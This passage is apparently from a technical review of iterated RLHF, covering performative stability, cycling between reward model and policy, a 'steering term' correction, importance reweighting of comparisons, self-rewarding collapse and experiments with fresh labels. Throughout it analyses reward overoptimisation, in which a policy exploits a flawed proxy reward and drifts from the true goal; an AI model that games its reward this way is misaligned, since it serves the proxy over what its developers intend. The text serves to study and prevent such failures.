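Training on the true reward would lead to the same average. The reward model still has the wrong shape, but its slope is right where the policy is now.

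In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of models whose predictions change the data they are later applied to. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use returns the same model. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the training loss.

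The example shows why this condition matters. If developers alternate between fully retraining the reward model and fully training the policy, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by −1/(4β).

| β | True gain, frozen reward model | Stable average of z | True gain at stable point | Full alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.11 | Converges |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | Alternates between 0 and 4 |
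| 0.125 | 0 | 2.67 | 1.78 | Swings grow |
| 0.05 | −30 | 3.33 | 1.94 | Swings grow |

At β = 0.25, training against the first reward model moves the policy from 0 to 4. The best slope for a reward model retrained at 4 is zero, so training against that model moves the policy back to 0. Retraining helps most when β is small, but fully alternating between retraining the reward model and optimizing the policy also fails when β is small.

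Keeping the old data can stop the cycle. At β = 0.25, equal amounts of data from m = 0 and m = 4 give a slope of 0.5, which puts the next policy at the stable point, m = 2. Adding data from that policy leaves the slope unchanged.

Another solution is to move the policy slowly. Borkar analysed this arrangement in 1997 as two-timescale stochastic approximation, in which one of two coupled updates has step sizes that become negligible compared with the other's. The fast variable settles while the slow one barely changes, so the slow one behaves as if the fast one were always at its resting point. With a fast reward model, the policy in the example follows

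dm/dt = (1 − m/4) − βm,

which leads to the stable point for every β. Even with no KL penalty, the policy stops at m = 4, where the true reward is highest.

When the policy and reward model move at similar speeds, the policy's update to m is s − βm and the reward model's update to s is (1 − m/4) − s. These updates are not the gradient of any single objective, because that would require s to affect the update to m exactly as m affects the update to s, and the two effects are 1 and −1/4. With small steps, m and s spiral into the stable point when β is between 0 and 2. The earlier error floors were derived for a fixed objective, so they do not cover this case.

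### A stable pair can still be wrong

The stable point can depend on which responses are compared. Suppose each new comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from π_ref. The true rewards of two responses differ by (z₁ − z₂)(1 − (z₁ + z₂)/8), and z₁ + z₂ now averages m instead of 2m, so the best slope becomes 1 − m/8. This slope measures the average improvement since π_ref rather than the improvement from moving further.

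The stable point is then m = 1/(β + 1/8), which approaches 8 as β goes to zero. At m = 8 the policy has lost all its gains, even though the reward model has unlimited exact ratings of current responses.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) prove a similar result in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Their policy gives a single response, a point y in space, and the true reward U(y) has one peak. The reward model is linear with no intercept, w · y. A penalty of (β/2)‖y‖² stands in for the KL penalty, and the policy always moves to its exact optimum, w/β. The reward model then takes a small step to reduce its squared error on that response.

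Every update to w is a multiple of w, so the policy stays on the line along which the reward model first pointed. It also overshoots the best point on that line. In the simulation, the peak has a height of 10 and lies at a distance of 3.5, and β is 0.2. Even a reward model that starts with a small slope pointing exactly at the peak takes the policy to a distance of 5.0, where the true reward is 5.0. The reward model also scores this response at 5.0, so it makes no error on the only response the policy gives.

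### The policy's influence on the next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues attribute such failures to a missing part of the gradient. They treat iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, leads. The reward model follows by choosing the parameters φ*(θ) that minimise its loss L on the policy's responses. The leader's objective is F(θ) = Ĵ(θ, φ*(θ)), and the chain rule gives

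∇F = ∇_θ Ĵ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ Ĵ, where dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ ∇²_φθ L.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ. The first term is the usual policy gradient. The second, the steering term, accounts for the policy's influence on its future reward model. PPO and similar methods ignore this second term.

The steering term acts like a bonus of g · I(y) added to each response's reward. Here g is the average gradient of the proxy reward with respect to φ, and the influence function I(y) describes how φ* would shift if response y counted slightly more in the reward model's training. With a squared-error loss, I(y) = −e(y) · H⁻¹∇_φ r̂(y), so an overrated response usually receives a negative bonus.

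But F is the proxy reward after retraining, not the true reward, so including the steering term does not always help. The one-feature example, with the reward model's score fixed at 0 for z = 0 and β close to zero, shows both possibilities.

| Responses compared | End point without steering | End point with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy and π_ref | m = 8, true gain 0 | m = 4, true gain 2.0 |
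| Both from current policy | m = 4, true gain 2.0 | m = 2, true gain 1.5 |

In the first row, the retrained reward model gives the correct average gain over π_ref. F therefore equals the true objective up to a constant, and the steering term exactly cancels the gradient bias. In the second row, the comparisons don't measure the gain over π_ref. Moving outwards lowers the retrained slope, and a policy whose update accounts for this effect stops too early. Gauthier and colleagues assume the setup in the first row when they analyse comparisons.

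#### What the theory assumes

The derivation assumes that the reward model trains close to convergence between policy updates and that the loss is strongly convex in φ, so that there is one best fit. The second assumption failed in Gauthier and colleagues' own neural-network test, where H had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 checkpoints they examined. They prove the gradient split under these assumptions, but they prove convergence to a bad end point only for the linear example.

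Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, drop strong convexity and reverse the order of the game, so that the reward model leads and the policy responds. Their objective is how well the reward model predicts preferences between its own policy's responses. Their algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−7/2) samples to come within ε of the best value of this objective, so halving ε takes about 11 times as many. The proof needs a condition that, like the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, rules out poor stationary points. As the linear example shows, predicting these preferences accurately does not guarantee a good policy.

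#### The correction and its tests

Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues replace H with the identity matrix and g with the gradient for the response itself. For squared error, the correction becomes −e(y)‖∇_φ r̂(y)‖² times a coefficient. They call the method foresighted policy optimisation. Calculating e(y) in this version requires the true reward. A second version instead uses the change in the reward model's predictions between two successive checkpoints, assuming that a falling score indicates an overrated response.

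In a test of the first version on a ten-dimensional problem with a small neural reward model, the ordinary policy first moved towards the best response and then drifted away, while the corrected policy came close to it. Simpler changes also helped. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse without any correction. Keeping all past data let the ordinary policy approach the best response, but increasing the number of retained samples from 1 to 500 did not help consistently.

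The language model test used Llama-3.2-1B with 500 prompts. At each step, the policy generated eight short responses and trained on the one with the highest score. The "true" reward was the likelihood of a response under a frozen copy of the starting model. Another model judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true reward beat ordinary training in 63% of comparisons, and the version without access did so in 55%.

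The 63% may be due as much to the extra information as to the steering term, since ordinary training chose responses without access to the true reward. The evidence for the practical version is weak. It comes from one training run, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties, and its one-sided p-value of 0.029 would be about 0.06 in a two-sided test. These comparisons also do not show that ordinary training had collapsed.

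### Reweighting the original comparisons

New labels are expensive. Ackermann and colleagues showed in 2025 how to retrain the reward model for the current policy without them. To correct for covariate shift, which remains even with unlimited comparisons from π_ref, they multiply each comparison's loss by

[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)],

where y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected responses. This is importance weighting. Comparisons of responses that the current policy often gives count for more, and with enough data the fit approaches the best one for that policy. In the one-feature example, the reweighted slope would be 1 − m/4, just as with new labels.

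Weighting the comparisons increases variance, because a few of them can receive most of the weight. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight. In the example, the effective number of comparisons falls by a factor of about exp(2m²). At m = 2, which is only 2 nats from π_ref, it falls from 280,000 to about 90.

In the language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights so much that they were far from the correction in the theorem. They capped each weight at 10 and raised the result to the power 0.001. A comparison could then count for at most 1.0023 times its original weight, and one whose responses had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still counted for 0.90 times as much as it originally did.

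The full method also does a reference reset each time it retrains the reward model. A gold reward model measured how often the resulting summaries beat the reference summaries.

| Model | PPO or GRPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

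The improvements are large, but reweighting probably explains only part of them. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%. Changing only the KL reference raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7% after three rounds. Flattening the weights less, by raising the exponent from 0.001 to values up to 0.03, produced no clear trend. These ablations used one seed each, so they do not give a reliable estimate of how much the weights contribute.

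### When the model supplies its own labels

In self-rewarding training, the labels come from the policy itself. A common method samples several answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. With two possible answers and many samples, this reinforces whichever answer the policy gives more than half the time. Always answering correctly and always answering incorrectly are therefore both stable outcomes, and training reaches the one that the starting policy favors.

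Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a study first released in October 2025, measure three properties of such rewards:

- *Noise* is the average absolute difference between the reward used and the true reward.
- *Coupling* is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used and the reward that the policy's own answers alone would produce. Majority voting by a single policy has the maximum value of 1.
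- *Skew* compares the balance of under-reward and over-reward with the balance that random flips would produce. Negative values mean too much over-reward.

Suppose 10 of 16 answers agree on a wrong result, 4 are correct, and 2 share another wrong result. Majority voting rewards the 10 and rejects the 4 correct ones, so it misjudges 14 answers, for a noise of 0.875. Rewarding each answer by its frequency gives a noise of 0.59. If training makes the policy more confident, so that 14 answers agree on the wrong result and only 2 are correct, voting misjudges every answer and its noise rises to 1.

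To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and, at high levels, caused collapse. Under the earlier sign rule, the threshold for symmetric flips is 50%. At the same noise level, over-reward did more harm than under-reward, which agrees with Egashira and colleagues' findings on systematic errors. Coupling strengthened correct updates when the majority was right, but strengthened harmful updates when the majority was wrong. In actual self-rewarding runs, the noise grew during training and shifted towards over-reward.

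The proposed remedy trains two copies of the model on different questions and rewards both by their pooled answers. When the pooled vote is less confident, the method relies more on answer frequencies and trains on fewer of the majority's answers. It merges the copies into one model at the end. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
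|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two copies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers as labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The remedy achieves an average accuracy close to that of training with correct labels. But every self-rewarding method reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in eight attempts, which suggests that these methods made existing answers more consistent but less varied. The two copies can also share mistakes, as the reward models in an ensemble can.

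### Evidence that fresh labels help

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining with labels from outside the loop. The study trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the KL penalty was almost zero (β = 0.0001).

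The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence for the methods that restarted each round from π_ref. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Each new policy could still move beyond the responses used to train the latest reward model.

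Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of the advantage probably came from having more data, since a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. At 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, but with larger reward models it did nearly as well as pooling the data.

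Wolf and colleagues also found that overoptimised policies were hard to repair. Restarting from π_ref in every round was the most reliable choice. Starting between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but did not rescue the worst runs. When they continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of randomness in the policy's responses. A policy that gives nearly identical responses provides few informative comparisons and rarely samples anything better. The one-feature example does not show this problem because its policy always keeps the same spread.

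### When to expect each outcome

Fresh labels should help most when the error comes from covariate shift, the labels come from outside the policy, and the policy still gives varied responses. Developers then need to compare current responses with one another, keep old data, and limit how far the policy moves between rounds. The gains in Wolf and colleagues' experiment fit this description. Cycling is more likely when the policy moves far between rounds and each reward model trains only on the newest data. A small reward model adds the risk of converging to the wrong point, as in Gauthier and colleagues' simulations. Reweighting can replace new labels only while the policy stays close enough to π_ref for the old comparisons to be informative.

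Self-rewarding works on questions where the model is already right more often than it makes any particular mistake. On other questions, further rounds of training reinforce its most common mistake, and only outside information can reverse this.

Retraining on human labels does not remove errors that the raters make every time. If raters in the one-feature example overvalue detail by 0.5 per unit of z, the retrained slope is 1.5 − m/4. With almost no KL penalty and a slowly moving policy, training settles at m = 6 instead of 4, and the true gain is 1.5 instead of 2.0. This is still far better than with a frozen reward model, but further rounds with the same raters would leave the policy at m = 6.
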